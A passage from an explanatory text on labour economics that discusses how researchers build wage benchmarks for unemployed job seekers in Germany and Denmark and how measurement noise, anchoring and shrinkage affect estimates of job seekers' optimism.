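Karl's benchmark is 600 + 740 + 80, or €1,420. The formula gives €1,580 for someone who earned €2,000 and worked for nine months, so the two methods give the same result for the group, but they differ by €160 for Karl. Of that difference, €60 is because his last wage was near the bottom of its bracket, and €100 is because the cells don't account for how steadily he had worked. If Karl expects €1,500, the first researcher, who uses the cells, records him as €80 too pessimistic, and the second, who uses the formula, records him as €80 too optimistic.

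The regression uses more detail about Karl. How much this matters depends on how strongly that detail predicts wages. In the Danish data, people whose previous wage was 10 percent higher than that of otherwise similar people have new wages only about 1.5 percent higher. So even in a wide bracket of previous wages, such as 50,000 to 75,000 kroner, the new wages of otherwise similar people at the top and bottom differ by only about 6 percent.

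The regression is also less sensitive to a single odd wage. If one of the 30 people in Karl's cell had found a job at €5,000 instead of €1,580, Karl's benchmark would rise by €114. The same wage would barely change a regression on tens of thousands of people. But a cell average reflects any combination of the cell's characteristics. If construction workers over 50 find especially low-paid jobs after a year without work, their cell's average will reflect that. The German model includes products of two variables at a time, so it can miss a pattern that depends on three or four together.

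The cell average has a clear advantage when respondents will see the benchmark, because a job seeker can read the seven characteristics, check that they fit and understand what the average means, which nobody could do with 470 coefficients. The Danish respondents could also be asked to guess the average for their own cell, a question with an exact right answer. But their survey answers determined their cells, so someone who ticked the wrong salary bracket saw the average for the wrong people. The German team instead took the last wage from the employer's report.

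### Choices a researcher has to defend

| | Caliendo and colleagues | Altmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training years | Jobs lost from January 2005 to May 2007 | Jobs started from 2013 to 2022 |
| Time window | First regular job within 24 months | New job after the same length of unemployment as the respondent |
| People included | Formerly full-time, jobless for at least three months | Formerly full-time or part-time, in cells of 30 or more |
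| Characteristics | 717 predictors, without occupation or industry | Seven characteristics, without region or longer work history |

Respondents cannot have influenced training records from before the survey, but the labour market may have changed since. In the German training data, 39 percent of people lived in western districts with unemployment above 9 percent, compared with 11 percent of respondents. The model corrects for this difference only if a district with 6 percent unemployment offered similar wages in 2005 and 2008. The researchers also retrained the model on people who had become unemployed in the same months as the respondents. The two sets of predictions had a correlation of 0.976, so the choice of years made little difference.

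The Danish average covers ten years and is not adjusted for inflation, because Altmann and colleagues wanted even respondents with little economic knowledge to understand it. If pay grew by 2 percent a year, an average over 2013 to 2022 would be about 11 percent below pay in late 2023, when the survey took place. But they found signs of this shortfall only among people whose previous wages had been very low. They suggest that Danish wages grew slowly for most of the decade and had not yet caught up with the inflation that followed the pandemic.

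The benchmark depends on how long a window researchers allow for finding work, because people who take longer usually earn less. Danes who found a job after more than two years earned about 12 percent less than similar people who found one within three months. A longer window therefore tends to lower the benchmark, while a shorter one leaves out the people who took longest to find work. Caliendo and colleagues also tried a nine-month window, which ended about six months after the average interview, because interviewers had asked about the chance of finding work in the next six months shortly before asking about wages. Respondents may have had that period in mind.

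Altmann and colleagues compare a Danish jobseeker who has been unemployed for five months with people who started work after four to six months of unemployment. This suits their question, which asked respondents what salary they themselves would be offered if a full-time offer came within four weeks. It is less suited to a forecast of the wage respondents will eventually earn, since many of them will still be looking for work a year later.

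Survey respondents and the people in the training data can differ even when both are sampled from the same population. The German respondents had worked for 8.6 months of the year before they became unemployed, compared with 10.7 months for the people in the training data. Respondents had also had more employers in the previous two years (2.55 compared with 1.49). The regression can adjust for these differences because it includes both variables, but it assumes that a month without work is associated with the same loss of pay in both groups.

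Each characteristic added to the benchmark brings it closer to the person's own situation, provided that the characteristic was fixed before the person formed the expectation. The number of job applications someone sends would probably improve the prediction, but optimists may send more applications, and the benchmark would then reflect some of the optimism it is meant to help measure.

The choice of characteristics can change individual benchmarks substantially. For one part of their study, Caliendo and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark without the detailed work history, because data security rules didn't allow them to use the linked records together with respondents' districts. The new predictions had a correlation of only 0.75 with the original ones. Using different training years had changed the predictions much less. Altmann and colleagues replaced their cell averages with LASSO predictions,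 first from the same characteristics and then with occupation, municipality and working hours added. Their estimate of how strongly people anchor their expectations to their previous wage hardly changed. A benchmark can therefore be uncertain for an individual like Karl and still be good enough to describe job seekers as a group.

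## How good are the predictions, and what might the worker know that they miss?

A benchmark is a prediction, so researchers can check it against the wages people later earn. Caliendo and colleagues did this for the 4,098 German respondents who started a regular job within 24 months. Altmann and colleagues did it for survey respondents who never saw the benchmark and for the other Danes who were unemployed in October 2023.

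| Predictor of later wages | People | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| German benchmark, net pay | 4,098 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| German respondents' own forecasts, net pay | 4,098 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Danish benchmark, survey respondents | 2,775 | 1.05 | 0.29 |
| Danish benchmark, other unemployed people | 38,585 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The slope is the average percentage by which later wages rise when the predictor is 1 percent higher. The German R² was 0.48 to 0.53 for gross pay, depending on which records the researchers used to build and test the model. It was 0.45 for net pay, and errors in the estimated taxes may explain part of the difference.

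### Why a slope of one can go with a low R²

Suppose a benchmark predicts wages of €1,200, €1,400 and €1,600 for three equal groups of workers. In each group, luck leaves half the workers earning €300 more than predicted and half earning €300 less. Each group's average wage equals its prediction, so a regression of actual wages on predicted wages has a slope of one. But the variance of the predicted wages is 26,667 and luck adds 90,000, so R² is 26,667/116,667, or 0.23. If luck raised or lowered wages by only €100, R² would be 0.73 and the slope would still be one.

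The slope matters most for comparing groups of workers. If it were 0.5, people whose benchmark was 20 percent above average would earn only about 10 percent above average. Those who correctly expected this would look pessimistic, and well-informed people with low benchmarks would look optimistic.

R² matters most when advising one person. At an R² of 0.29, the typical error is still 84 percent as large as it would be if the researcher predicted the average wage for everyone. The Danish figures are therefore good estimates of what similar people earn but poor forecasts of a particular job seeker's wage.

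Neither number shows whether the benchmarks are right on average, because both stay the same if every wage turns out 10 percent higher than predicted. Researchers also have to compare the average benchmark with the average actual wage. In Germany the average benchmark was €1,173, and respondents who found work earned €1,190 on average.

The German benchmark predicted later wages better than the respondents did. The respondents may still have known things that the records don't show. To find out, a researcher has to check whether, among people with the same benchmark prediction, those who expected higher wages also earned more.

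### Why did optimists earn more?

Caliendo and colleagues found that, among people with the same benchmark and similar personal characteristics, those who expected 10 percent more earned about 3.1 percent more once they found work. Suppose two groups have a benchmark of €1,300. One expects to earn €1,300, and the other, like Jana, expects €1,500. If the first group earns €1,300, the second earns about €1,360.

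One explanation is that the optimists knew something the predictions missed. Jana may have a former colleague who will recommend her, or she may have accepted low pay in her last job because it was close to home. Another explanation is that optimism itself raised their pay, because they turned down offers that others would have taken. They also sent about 1.6 percent more applications for each 10 percent of extra optimism, so they may have had more offers to choose from.

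The two explanations have different implications for how quickly optimists find work. Holding out delays finding a job, but knowing about a good opportunity should not. In the German data, people who were 10 percent more optimistic were about 1.7 percentage points more likely to rate their chances of finding a job within six months as very good, but about 0.5 points less likely to find one. This supports the idea that they held out, although the difference in finding a job is small and only weakly significant.

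Pessimists also found work less often than people whose expectations were close to the benchmark. If selectiveness were all that mattered, they should have found jobs faster. Some may have known about a handicap, such as poor health, that the records don't show, or they may have searched less because they expected little from searching.

An experiment can change people's beliefs without changing what they know about themselves. When Altmann and colleagues told very optimistic Danes what similar workers earned, those who found jobs had slightly lower hourly wages than equally optimistic people who were not told. So some of optimists' extra pay probably comes from optimism itself.

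Private information can justify only part of the Germans' optimism. If it explained all of it, people who expected 10 percent more would have earned 10 percent more, but they earned only 3.1 percent more. So even if none of that extra pay came from holding out, only about a third of the extra optimism was justified. The true share could be somewhat higher, because random noise in the recorded expectations weakens their link with wages.

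### Personality

Workers know about their own personality, which employment records leave out. The German survey measured five traits, including locus of control, which is how far people believe their own actions determine what happens to them. Caliendo and colleagues tested whether these traits predicted the later wages of 3,959 respondents, before and after taking the benchmark into account. The table shows the approximate wage difference for a one-unit higher score on each trait.

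| Trait | Without the benchmark | Among people with the same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Internal locus of control | +3.9% | +1.4% |
| Openness | +2.9% | +0.4% |
| Extraversion | −2.9% | −0.4% |
| Neuroticism | −4.1% | +0.2% |
| Conscientiousness | −0.1% | +0.2% |

Four traits predicted wages on their own, but only locus of control still did so among people with the same benchmark. The five traits together were no longer statistically significant (p = 0.247), probably because personality had already affected people's past wages and work history, which the benchmark includes.

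People with a strong internal locus of control were about 1 percent more optimistic than others and earned 1.4 percent more than their benchmark implied, so their extra optimism seems justified. People who were more open to experience were 1.7 percent more optimistic, but earned only 0.4 percent more than their benchmark implied.

However, this is a limited test of private information. The five traits explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in wages to begin with, and the test doesn't cover more specific knowledge, such as a friend's promise of work.

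### A survey of earnings risk in Denmark

Caplin and colleagues studied private information among people with jobs. In January 2021 they asked 10,942 employed Danes aged 20 to 65 about the year ahead:

1. Respondents gave the chances that they would stay with their employer throughout 2021, lose their job, quit, or leave for some other reason.
2. Those who saw some chance of losing their job or quitting gave the chances that they would be back at work within 1, 3, 12 and 24 months.
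3. For each case they thought possible, respondents gave the lowest and highest amounts they might earn in a year. If they expected to change jobs, this meant the first 12 months in the new job. The website divided the range into six equal parts, and respondents distributed 20 balls among them, each worth a 5 percent chance.

| Event | Average chance | Expected time out of work | Expected change in annual pay |
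|---|---|---|---|
| Staying | 83% | none | +3% |
| Quitting | 11% | 4.5 months | +7% |
| Losing the job | 6% | 6.8 months | −11% |

The researchers combined each person's answers into a single forecast for 2021 by simulating 20,000 possible years. Suppose Mette earned 400,000 kroner in 2020. She sees a 90 percent chance of staying in her job and earning 412,000, and a 10 percent chance of losing it, spending six months out of work and then finding a job that pays 360,000 a year. If she lost her job at the start of the year, she would earn 180,000 in 2021. Her expected earnings are 0.9 × 412,000 + 0.1 × 180,000, or 388,800 kroner. That is 2.8 percent less than she earned in 2020, even though she will probably get a raise.

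The team then checked the answers against administrative data. At each age, the average stated chance of staying was close to the share of employees who actually stayed. Expected time out of work also matched the records well, at about five months for people under 50 and much longer for older workers. Across 20 groups of respondents sorted by expected earnings growth, actual growth rose almost one for one with expected growth (a slope of 1.03).

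The researchers also pooled everyone's forecasts and compared them with the actual changes in earnings across the population. Both distributions had a sharp peak near zero and long tails, but they differed for people aged 30 to 50, whose forecasts gave large losses more weight than they had in the records.

People forecast a much narrower range of earnings growth for themselves than records would suggest. Caplin and colleagues measured risk by the interdecile range, the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of possible earnings growth. It averaged 0.18 in people's own forecasts (in logs, so roughly 18 percentage points) and 0.57 to 0.63 in the records. Depending on the group, risk estimated from records was two to six times as large as the risk in people's own forecasts.

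The gap arises because workers expect different changes in earnings. Suppose two workers have the same job and pay. One expects a promotion and a 10 percent raise, while the other plans to work fewer hours and expects a 10 percent drop. Each is equally likely to end up 5 points above or below the change they expect. A researcher who sees only their earnings finds changes between −15 and +15 percent and may conclude that both face large risks. The variance of the pooled forecasts equals the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance of their means. Here that is 25 + 100 = 125, although each worker faces a variance of only 25.

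More detailed records hardly improve the predictions. Age, earnings, sex, education, past earnings growth, recent unemployment and sector together explained only 2.9 percent of the differences in expected growth. Comparing people only with others who shared these characteristics reduced the interdecile range in the records from 0.63 to 0.57.

### Private information or overconfidence?

Narrow forecasts could also mean that people are too sure of themselves, as Dominitz found among Americans. Pooling the forecasts helps to check for this. If the two workers in the example had wrongly believed that they could be off by only 1 point, their pooled forecasts would have had a variance of 1 + 100 = 101, less than the variance of 125 in their actual earnings changes. In the Danish survey, the pooled forecasts were about as spread out as actual earnings growth, so people do not seem to have underestimated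 their risk on average.

This argument works only if people don't exaggerate how much their prospects differ, because such exaggeration would widen the pooled forecasts and could hide overconfidence. The slope of 1.03 suggests that they don't. Some people may still have been too sure and others too cautious, which comparisons of averages and pooled data could miss. A more direct test, which Dominitz used, is to count how many people end up below a given percentile of their own forecast.

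Private information is therefore the better explanation for the Danish result, but the unemployed Germans may not have been as well informed. Most of the Danes were predicting next year's pay in a job they already had, while the Germans had to guess the wage of a job that nobody had offered them yet, and on average they guessed too high.

### Job seekers, caseworkers and an algorithm

A forecast can be too optimistic and still contain information that the records lack. In *Predicting Re-Employment*, van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues (2023) show this for forecasts of finding a job. They interviewed 1,158 newly unemployed Germans four to six weeks after the job loss and asked each for the percentage chance that they would find a job within six months. Caseworkers at the employment agency had separately recorded whether they expected each person to find work within six months, usually after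 a first meeting of about 50 minutes.

The researchers also trained a random forest on the records of people who had become unemployed a year earlier. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data. Each tree repeatedly splits past job seekers by characteristics such as age or work history to separate those who found jobs from those who didn't.

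| Source of prediction | Share predicted to find work | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Job seekers | almost 80% | 63.0% |
| Caseworkers | 53% | 59.7% |
| Random forest | 67% | 64.7% |

In fact, 53 percent found work. The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance, and none of the three did much better than predicting that everyone would find a job, which would have been right 53 percent of the time. Even a perfect forecaster would often be wrong about individuals. If someone has a 60 percent chance of finding a job, the best prediction is that they will, and it is wrong 40 percent of the time. For this reason *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026), a study of French job seekers, defines a forecast error as the gap between the stated chance and the underlying probability, not the actual outcome.

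Combining the predictions worked better. The random forest alone had an R² of 0.084 for whether people found work. Adding the job seekers' own predictions raised it to 0.130, while adding the caseworkers' raised it only to 0.102. Using all three gave an R² of 0.140. A rule that predicted a job only if both the algorithm and the job seeker did was right 66.2 percent of the time, but the researchers derived and tested it on the same people, so it might be less accurate for others.

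Job seekers were far too hopeful, but their answers still added information because those who gave higher chances of finding work did find it more often. Their main mistake was overestimating their chances overall. If only answers of at least 87 percent had counted as predictions of success, the predicted share of people finding work would have matched the actual share.

*Biases-Informed Job Search Guidance* (2026) found something similar in France. The researchers divided job seekers into four groups by how far their stated chances of finding work were likely to be from their real chances. In the most overoptimistic group, 59.3 percent found work within six months, compared with 36.2 percent of the pessimists. The overoptimistic were right that their prospects were better, but they overestimated how much better. This may not be true of wage forecasts, since someone with an upcoming interview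 may know more about their chance of getting the job than about its pay.

### How a benchmark ages

Benchmarks use past wages, so they are too low when pay grows, which makes job seekers look more optimistic than they are. The slope and R² don't show this problem if all pay grows by the same percentage, but uneven growth does change the slope. Altmann and colleagues found, for example, that the Danish benchmark was too low mainly for people whose previous wages had been very low.

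Newer records do not always give better predictions. When Caliendo and colleagues replaced their training data with records from the same months as the survey, average optimism fell from 0.170 to 0.154 in logs. But the new model predicted respondents' gross wages slightly less well, with an R² of 0.48 instead of 0.51, perhaps because the newer records covered only about a quarter as many people. With newer data, van den Berg and colleagues' algorithm had a 0.712 chance of ranking a random person who found work above a random person who didn't, up slightly from 0.702.

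Using Swedish records, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2023) found in *The Nature of Long-Term Unemployment* that individuals' risk of long-term unemployment rose and fell with the business cycle, but their ranking by risk stayed fairly stable from year to year. If wages behave similarly, a benchmark estimated before a recession can still show which workers have better prospects than others, but it will be less reliable for judging whether workers are too optimistic on average.

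The training data include wages only for people who found work. About 24 percent of the German respondents did not find a regular job within 24 months, and nobody knows what they would have earned. If they would have earned 10 percent less than similar people who found work, the average for everyone would be 2.4 percent below the benchmark. Job seekers would then be slightly more optimistic than they appear. Comparing the benchmark with later wages cannot reveal this, because the comparison also leaves out people without a job.

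In a recession, this selection can even raise the benchmark while everyone's prospects get worse. Suppose that, of 100 job seekers who look alike in the records, 50 can earn €1,600 and 50 can earn €1,200. In a good year they all find work, and the benchmark is €1,400. Then a recession cuts pay by 5 percent, to €1,520 and €1,140, and only 45 of the stronger candidates and 15 of the weaker ones find jobs. Their average wage is €1,425, so the benchmark rises by €25.

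## What does the slope between beliefs and benchmarks measure, and what distorts it?

Once researchers have a benchmark for each person, they can check whether people with better prospects expect higher wages, and how much higher. They fit a straight line,

S = β₀ + β₁ × O + error,

where S is the expected wage, O is the benchmark, β₁ is the slope and β₀ is the intercept. Caliendo and colleagues put both wages in logs. Most of the examples below are in euros, but the reasoning is the same.

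### Accurate, uniformly wrong or too flat

| Pattern | Line | Expected wage at a benchmark of €1,000 | at €1,500 | at €2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | S = O | €1,000 | €1,500 | €2,000 |
| Uniformly optimistic | S = 200 + O | €1,200 | €1,700 | €2,200 |
| Uniformly pessimistic | S = −200 + O | €800 | €1,300 | €1,800 |
| Too flat | S = 800 + 0.6 × O | €1,400 | €1,700 | €2,000 |

When the slope is below one, the error depends on the benchmark, and the intercept only helps to find the benchmark at which expectations are right on average. That benchmark is β₀/(1 − β₁), which in the last row is 800/0.4, or €2,000. People with higher benchmarks would be pessimistic.

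In the German data the slope is 0.74 and average optimism is 0.17 in logs, which puts the crossing point, where beliefs equal benchmarks, at about €2,100 a month after tax. That is nearly twice the typical benchmark, so almost everyone's benchmark is below it, in the range where beliefs tend to be too high. The flat slope therefore appears as strong optimism among people with poor prospects and mild optimism among those with good ones.

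Studies often report that slope and also report that optimism, S − O, is greatest among people with low benchmarks. These are the same finding. Subtracting O from both sides of the equation gives

S − O = β₀ + (β₁ − 1) × O + error.

In the last row of the table, optimism falls from €400 to €200 to zero as the benchmark rises. Its slope is −0.4, which is the belief slope of 0.6 minus 1. Treating the optimism slope as confirmation of the belief slope therefore counts the same evidence twice, and anything that distorts one distorts the other equally.

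### Private information does not change the slope

Suppose workers know exactly what they will earn, while the researcher knows only the average for people with the same records.

| Benchmark | Share of workers | Expected and actual wage | Error the researcher finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,200 | a quarter | €1,000 | −€200 |
| €1,200 | a quarter | €1,400 | +€200 |
| €1,600 | a quarter | €1,300 | −€300 |
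| €1,600 | a quarter | €1,900 | +€300 |

Every worker's forecast is perfect, but the researcher finds an error for each one because the forecasts differ from the benchmarks. Workers with a benchmark of €1,200 still expect €1,200 on average, and those with a benchmark of €1,600 expect €1,600, so the slope is one.

The slope is one whenever expectations are correct, even if workers know more than the records show. A correct expectation can be written as S = O + p, where O is the benchmark and p is what the worker knows beyond the records. Because O is the true average for people with the same records, p averages zero among them, and therefore at every level of O. The covariance of S and O then equals the variance of O, and dividing the covariance by the variance gives a slope of one.

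The argument assumes that the benchmark is the true average for the kind of people who answer the survey. Suppose that respondents with a benchmark of €1,200 are more diligent than the workers behind that figure and earn €1,300 on average, while respondents with a benchmark of €1,600 earn €1,600 on average. Accurate beliefs would then rise by €300 when the benchmark rises by €400, a slope of 0.75. A regression of later wages on the benchmark would have the same slope, so researchers can detect the problem among people who find work. The slopes in that regression were 0.95 in Germany and 1.00 to 1.05 in Denmark.

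Expecting a slope of one also assumes that workers know at least as much as the records contain. If half of a group can earn €1,200 and half €1,600, and nobody can tell which half they belong to, everyone sensibly expects €1,400 and the slope is zero. A slope below one therefore shows that people do not use all the information in the benchmark, perhaps because of wishful thinking or because they never had the information.

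### Noise in the benchmark flattens the slope

Now suppose that workers are right about their prospects and the researcher's benchmark is €200 too high or too low. The four groups are equally large.

| True average | Error in the benchmark | Recorded benchmark | Expected wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,200 | −€200 | €1,000 | €1,200 |
| €1,200 | +€200 | €1,400 | €1,200 |
| €1,600 | −€200 | €1,400 | €1,600 |
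| €1,600 | +€200 | €1,800 | €1,600 |

People with a recorded benchmark of €1,000 expect €1,200, those with €1,400 expect €1,400 on average, and those with €1,800 expect €1,600, so the slope of expectations on benchmarks is 0.5. A researcher would conclude that people with poor prospects are too optimistic and people with good prospects too pessimistic, even though nobody in the example is wrong.

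If the noise is unrelated to the true averages and to beliefs, it leaves the covariance with beliefs unchanged but increases the variance of the benchmark. The slope therefore shrinks by the factor

Var(signal) / (Var(signal) + Var(noise)),

where the signal is the true average. Here both variances are 40,000, so the factor is 0.5. If the true slope were 0.8, the researcher would find 0.4.

Only errors in the average itself count as noise. They arise when the average comes from too few people, when a person's recorded characteristics are wrong, or when the researcher guesses the wrong tax class. Leaving out occupation, as the German benchmark does, does not necessarily add noise, because the benchmark can still be the right average for people with the same recorded characteristics.

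In the Danish study, averages of 30 wages are typically off by about 1,460 kroner. If true averages vary across groups with a standard deviation of 4,000 kroner, this error shrinks the slope to 0.88 times what it would otherwise be. For averages of 190 wages, the slope shrinks to 0.98 times that value.

The regression of later wages on the benchmark also gives a rough idea of how much noise the benchmark contains, because noise flattens its slope by the same factor as the slope for beliefs. In Germany, even if noise caused the whole gap between the later-wage slope and one, correcting for it would raise the slope for beliefs only from 0.74 to about 0.77.

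### Errors in the last wage can hide anchoring

The slope between expected wages and benchmarks is a poor measure of anchoring, which means expecting a wage too close to one's last wage. Suppose one group last earned €1,200 and has a benchmark of €1,100, while another last earned €2,000 and has a benchmark of €1,700. If everyone expects their last wage, the slope is 800/600, or 1.33, because people with high last wages also tend to have high benchmarks.

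Researchers therefore compare changes by subtracting the last wage, P, from both S and O and regressing S − P on O − P. The slope is one if people expect exactly the change that the benchmark predicts, and zero if they expect their last wage regardless of the benchmark.

However, an error in the recorded last wage affects both sides of the comparison between beliefs and benchmarks. Suppose four equally large groups of Danish workers all earned 30,000 kroner and expect 30,000 again. Two groups have a benchmark of 28,000 and two have a benchmark of 32,000. In each pair, one group reports a last wage that is 2,000 too high in the survey, and the other reports one that is 2,000 too low.

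| Benchmark | Reported last wage | Benchmark change | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28,000 | 32,000 | −4,000 | −2,000 |
| 28,000 | 28,000 | 0 | +2,000 |
| 32,000 | 32,000 | 0 | −2,000 |
| 32,000 | 28,000 | +4,000 | +2,000 |

The slope is 0.5, although the true slope is zero. Someone who reports too high a last wage seems to expect a pay cut and also seems to face one, so the two errors look like good judgement. If V is the variance of the true benchmark change and N is the variance of the misreporting, the measured slope is

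(β₁ × V + N) / (V + N),

which is an average of the true slope and one. Noise in the benchmark makes accurate people look anchored, while noise in the last wage makes anchored people look accurate.

Altmann and colleagues reduced this problem by controlling for the last wage, which lowered their slope from 0.63 to 0.49. With this control, the slope describes differences between people who had the same last wage. Subtracting that wage from both their expected wages and their benchmarks doesn't change those differences, so 0.49 means that a person with a 10 percent higher benchmark expects a wage about 5 percent higher.

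In the German study, Caliendo and colleagues regressed S − O on the benchmark, the last wage and a set of personal characteristics, and the coefficient on the benchmark was −0.544. Adding one gives a slope of 0.46, much lower than the 0.74 without controls and close to the Danish result. But these controls also went into the benchmark, so holding them constant removes much of the benchmark's real variation but not its noise. The true slope among otherwise similar people may therefore be somewhat higher.

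Anchoring can result from sensible reasoning. In *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options*, Jäger, Roth and colleagues (2024) asked employed Germans how their pay would change if they had to leave their jobs. They describe a model in which workers don't know what employers pay on average and treat their own wage as a clue. Suppose a woman who earns €2,600 initially thinks, correctly, that the average is €3,000, but gives her own wage a weight of 90 percent. She then expects €2,640 elsewhere, a gain of €40 instead of €400. A similar worker at another firm who earns €3,400 and reasons the same way expects to lose €40 instead of €400. The slope is 0.1, and it would be higher if they gave their own wages less weight.

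### Empirical Bayes shrinkage

Noise was a serious problem for Jäger and colleagues. For each respondent, their main benchmark was the average wage change of coworkers who had left the same firm, drawn unemployment benefit and then found another job. Some firms had only a handful of such leavers, so one person's lucky wage gain could make the firm look like a good place to leave.

Empirical Bayes shrinkage moves each firm's average towards the average for all firms, and moves it further when the firm's figure rests on fewer people. It works as follows:

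1. Calculate the average wage change of each firm's leavers, and the sampling variance of that average, s²/n, where s² is the variance among individual leavers and n is their number.
2. Estimate how much firms truly differ. This variance, T, is the variance of the firms' averages minus the mean sampling variance.
3. Give the firm's own average a weight of w = T / (T + s²/n).
4. Replace the firm's average with w × its own average + (1 − w) × the overall average.
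5. Regress beliefs on these new figures.

Suppose the overall average is a gain of 2 percent, true firm averages have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and individual leavers vary around their firm's average with a standard deviation of 30 points. Leavers at two firms gained 20 percent on average.

| | Firm with 3 leavers | Firm with 300 leavers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling variance | 900/3 = 300 | 900/300 = 3 |
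| Weight on the firm's own average | 100/400 = 0.25 | 100/103 = 0.97 |
| Benchmark after shrinkage | 6.5% | 19.5% |

The earlier example of noisy benchmarks shows why shrinkage can correct the slope. Half of the variance in that example was noise, so the weight is 0.5. Shrinking recorded benchmarks of €1,000, €1,400 and €1,800 halfway towards the mean of €1,400 gives €1,200, €1,400 and €1,600. People with these recorded benchmarks expect exactly the shrunken amounts on average, so the slope is one again.

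Chen, Gu and Kwon (2025) show in *Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not correct the measurement error in regression* that shrinkage is less reliable when some benchmarks are noisier than others. The correction requires that, among people with the same true benchmark, beliefs are unrelated to the amount of noise. Suppose half of all employees work at firms with 3 leavers and expect no change in pay whatever the firm's true average. The other half work at firms with 300 leavers and have accurate beliefs. The true slope across all employees is 0.5. After shrinkage, benchmarks hardly vary among the small firms but still vary a lot among the large ones, so the large firms dominate the regression and the estimated slope is about 0.80.

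Chen and colleagues recommend an older correction, which multiplies the uncorrected slope by

Var(recorded benchmark) / (Var(recorded benchmark) − mean sampling variance).

In this example, multiplying the uncorrected slope of 0.20 by about 2.5 gives the correct slope of 0.5. There is a proof that no other method can improve on this correction in large samples without stronger assumptions. If the noise is equally large for everyone, the two methods give the same answer.

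Firms with few leavers are often small, and their employees may well form beliefs differently, so this problem could affect the slopes from Jäger and colleagues. But their slope was still far below one when they used only larger firms, where the noise is smaller.

### Split-sample instrumental variables

Another remedy uses two independent measurements of the same benchmark. An instrumental variable is a variable that researchers use to isolate the reliable part of another one. Jäger and colleagues created one by dividing each firm's leavers at random:

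1. Split the leavers into halves A and B, and calculate the average wage change in each half.
2. Regress the average of half A on the average of half B. The halves contain different people, so individual luck in one does not predict luck in the other. The slope is the share of the variance in half B that is signal.
3. Regress beliefs on the average of half B. Noise flattens this slope by the same share.
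4. Divide the slope from step 3 by the slope from step 2.

Suppose the signal has a variance of 100 and each half adds noise with a variance of 60. The slope in step 2 is then 100/160, or 0.625. If the true slope for beliefs is 0.2, step 3 gives 0.2 × 0.625, or 0.125, and dividing that by 0.625 recovers 0.2.

The slope in step 2 was 0.62 in the German data on leavers, so more than a third of the variation in the half-sample averages was noise. Each half needs enough people to be informative, so Jäger and colleagues required at least four leavers per firm, compared with two for shrinkage. This left 132 respondents instead of 206. The two methods raised the slope between beliefs and benchmarks from 0.03 to 0.07 and 0.11 respectively, still far from one.

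Splitting the sample removes only errors that the two halves do not share. If most of a firm's leavers left during a local slump, both halves will show unusually poor wage changes, and the method will treat them as signal.

### When the beliefs contain the errors

Random noise in the expected wage makes the estimated slope less precise but does not flatten it, because beliefs are the dependent variable and the average belief at each benchmark level stays the same. In the own-outcome test, forecasts are the explanatory variable, so the same noise flattens the slope.

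Answers do not seem very noisy, at least over a few minutes. When Jäger and colleagues asked people the same question twice in one survey, the second answer rose by 0.98 units for each one-unit increase in the first, although some respondents may have remembered their first answer.

Rounding does not distort the slope if it is as likely to raise an answer as to lower it at every benchmark level, but some rounding is systematic. Jäger and colleagues first asked employees whether their pay elsewhere would be higher, the same or lower, and about 40 percent expected no change. If people who expect to gain or lose 3 percent choose "the same", their answers move towards zero and the slope becomes too flat. The slope was still far below one when the researchers left out everyone who answered "the same".

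A few extreme answers can also change the slope. Suppose 50 people with a benchmark of €1,000 a month and 50 with a benchmark of €2,000 all have accurate beliefs, but one person in the first group gives a yearly wage of €12,000 instead of a monthly one. The average expectation in that group rises to €1,220, and the slope falls from 1 to 0.78. If wages are in logs, it falls only to 0.93. Researchers often limit this effect by winsorising, which means replacing every value beyond a chosen percentile with the value at that percentile. Altmann and colleagues did this at the 5th and 95th percentiles in their main analysis of how information changes expectations, and Jäger and colleagues at 2 percent. However, winsorising also moves the answers of people who really do expect very high or very low pay toward the middle.

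Mismatched definitions are a greater danger because they affect some benchmark levels more than others. Suppose tax is 30 percent of everything above €1,000 a month. Workers who earn €1,500 and €3,000 gross take home €1,350 and €2,400. If they correctly forecast their net pay and a researcher compares their forecasts with gross benchmarks, the slope in logs is 0.83 instead of 1, because progressive taxes narrow the relative gap between high and low earners.

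Differences in working hours can instead raise the slope above 1. Suppose a quarter of the people with a full-time benchmark of €1,200 plan to work half-time and expect €600, while the rest expect €1,200. The group's average expectation is then €1,050. If everyone with a benchmark of €1,600 plans to work full-time and expects that amount, the slope is 1.38.

### How the German slope holds up

Caliendo and colleagues repeated their regression with different samples and benchmarks. The standard errors are between 0.012 and 0.017, so every slope in the table is many standard errors below one.

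| Version | Slope | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.735 | 5,376 |
| Only respondents who found work | 0.699 | 4,180 |
| Benchmark from people who lost jobs in the survey period | 0.708 | 5,376 |
| Main benchmark, with the survey-period benchmark as instrument | 0.740 | 5,376 |
| Benchmark from people who found work within nine months | 0.736 | 5,376 |
| Benchmark rounded to the nearest €50 | 0.731 | 5,376 |
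| Benchmark rounded to the nearest €100 | 0.728 | 5,376 |
| Benchmark rounded to the nearest €250 | 0.691 | 5,376 |
| Only people looking for full-time work | 0.684 | 4,284 |
| Only people expecting to work 35 to 45 hours | 0.639 | 4,396 |
| Only unmarried people | 0.747 | 3,229 |

The instrument follows the same logic as the split sample. The two benchmarks come from different groups of unemployed people, so chance errors in one training sample should not recur in the other. Using the instrument raised the slope by only 0.005, which suggests that these errors have little effect. However, both benchmarks use the same recorded characteristics and the same method of calculating tax, so the instrument can't remove errors that come from either. Among unmarried respondents, whose tax is easier to calculate, the slope was only slightly higher.

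Respondents tend to give round figures, so the researchers rounded the benchmarks to make the two comparable. Rounding to the nearest €250 moves a benchmark by up to €125, and this added noise probably explains why the slope is lower with rounded benchmarks.

The two restrictions on working hours lowered the slope the most. If people who planned to work fewer hours mostly had low benchmarks, they made the main slope steeper, as in the half-time example. The main estimate would then slightly overstate how strongly expectations about full-time pay respond to the benchmark.

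### How the Danish slope holds up

Altmann and colleagues tested the slope for changes from the last wage, using only people who had worked full-time. They tested it for people's guesses about both comparable workers' wages and their own next offer.

| Version | Wage of comparable workers | Own next offer |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Instrument that ignores the last wage | 0.46 | 0.39 |
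| Characteristics from both survey and records | 0.44 | 0.39 |
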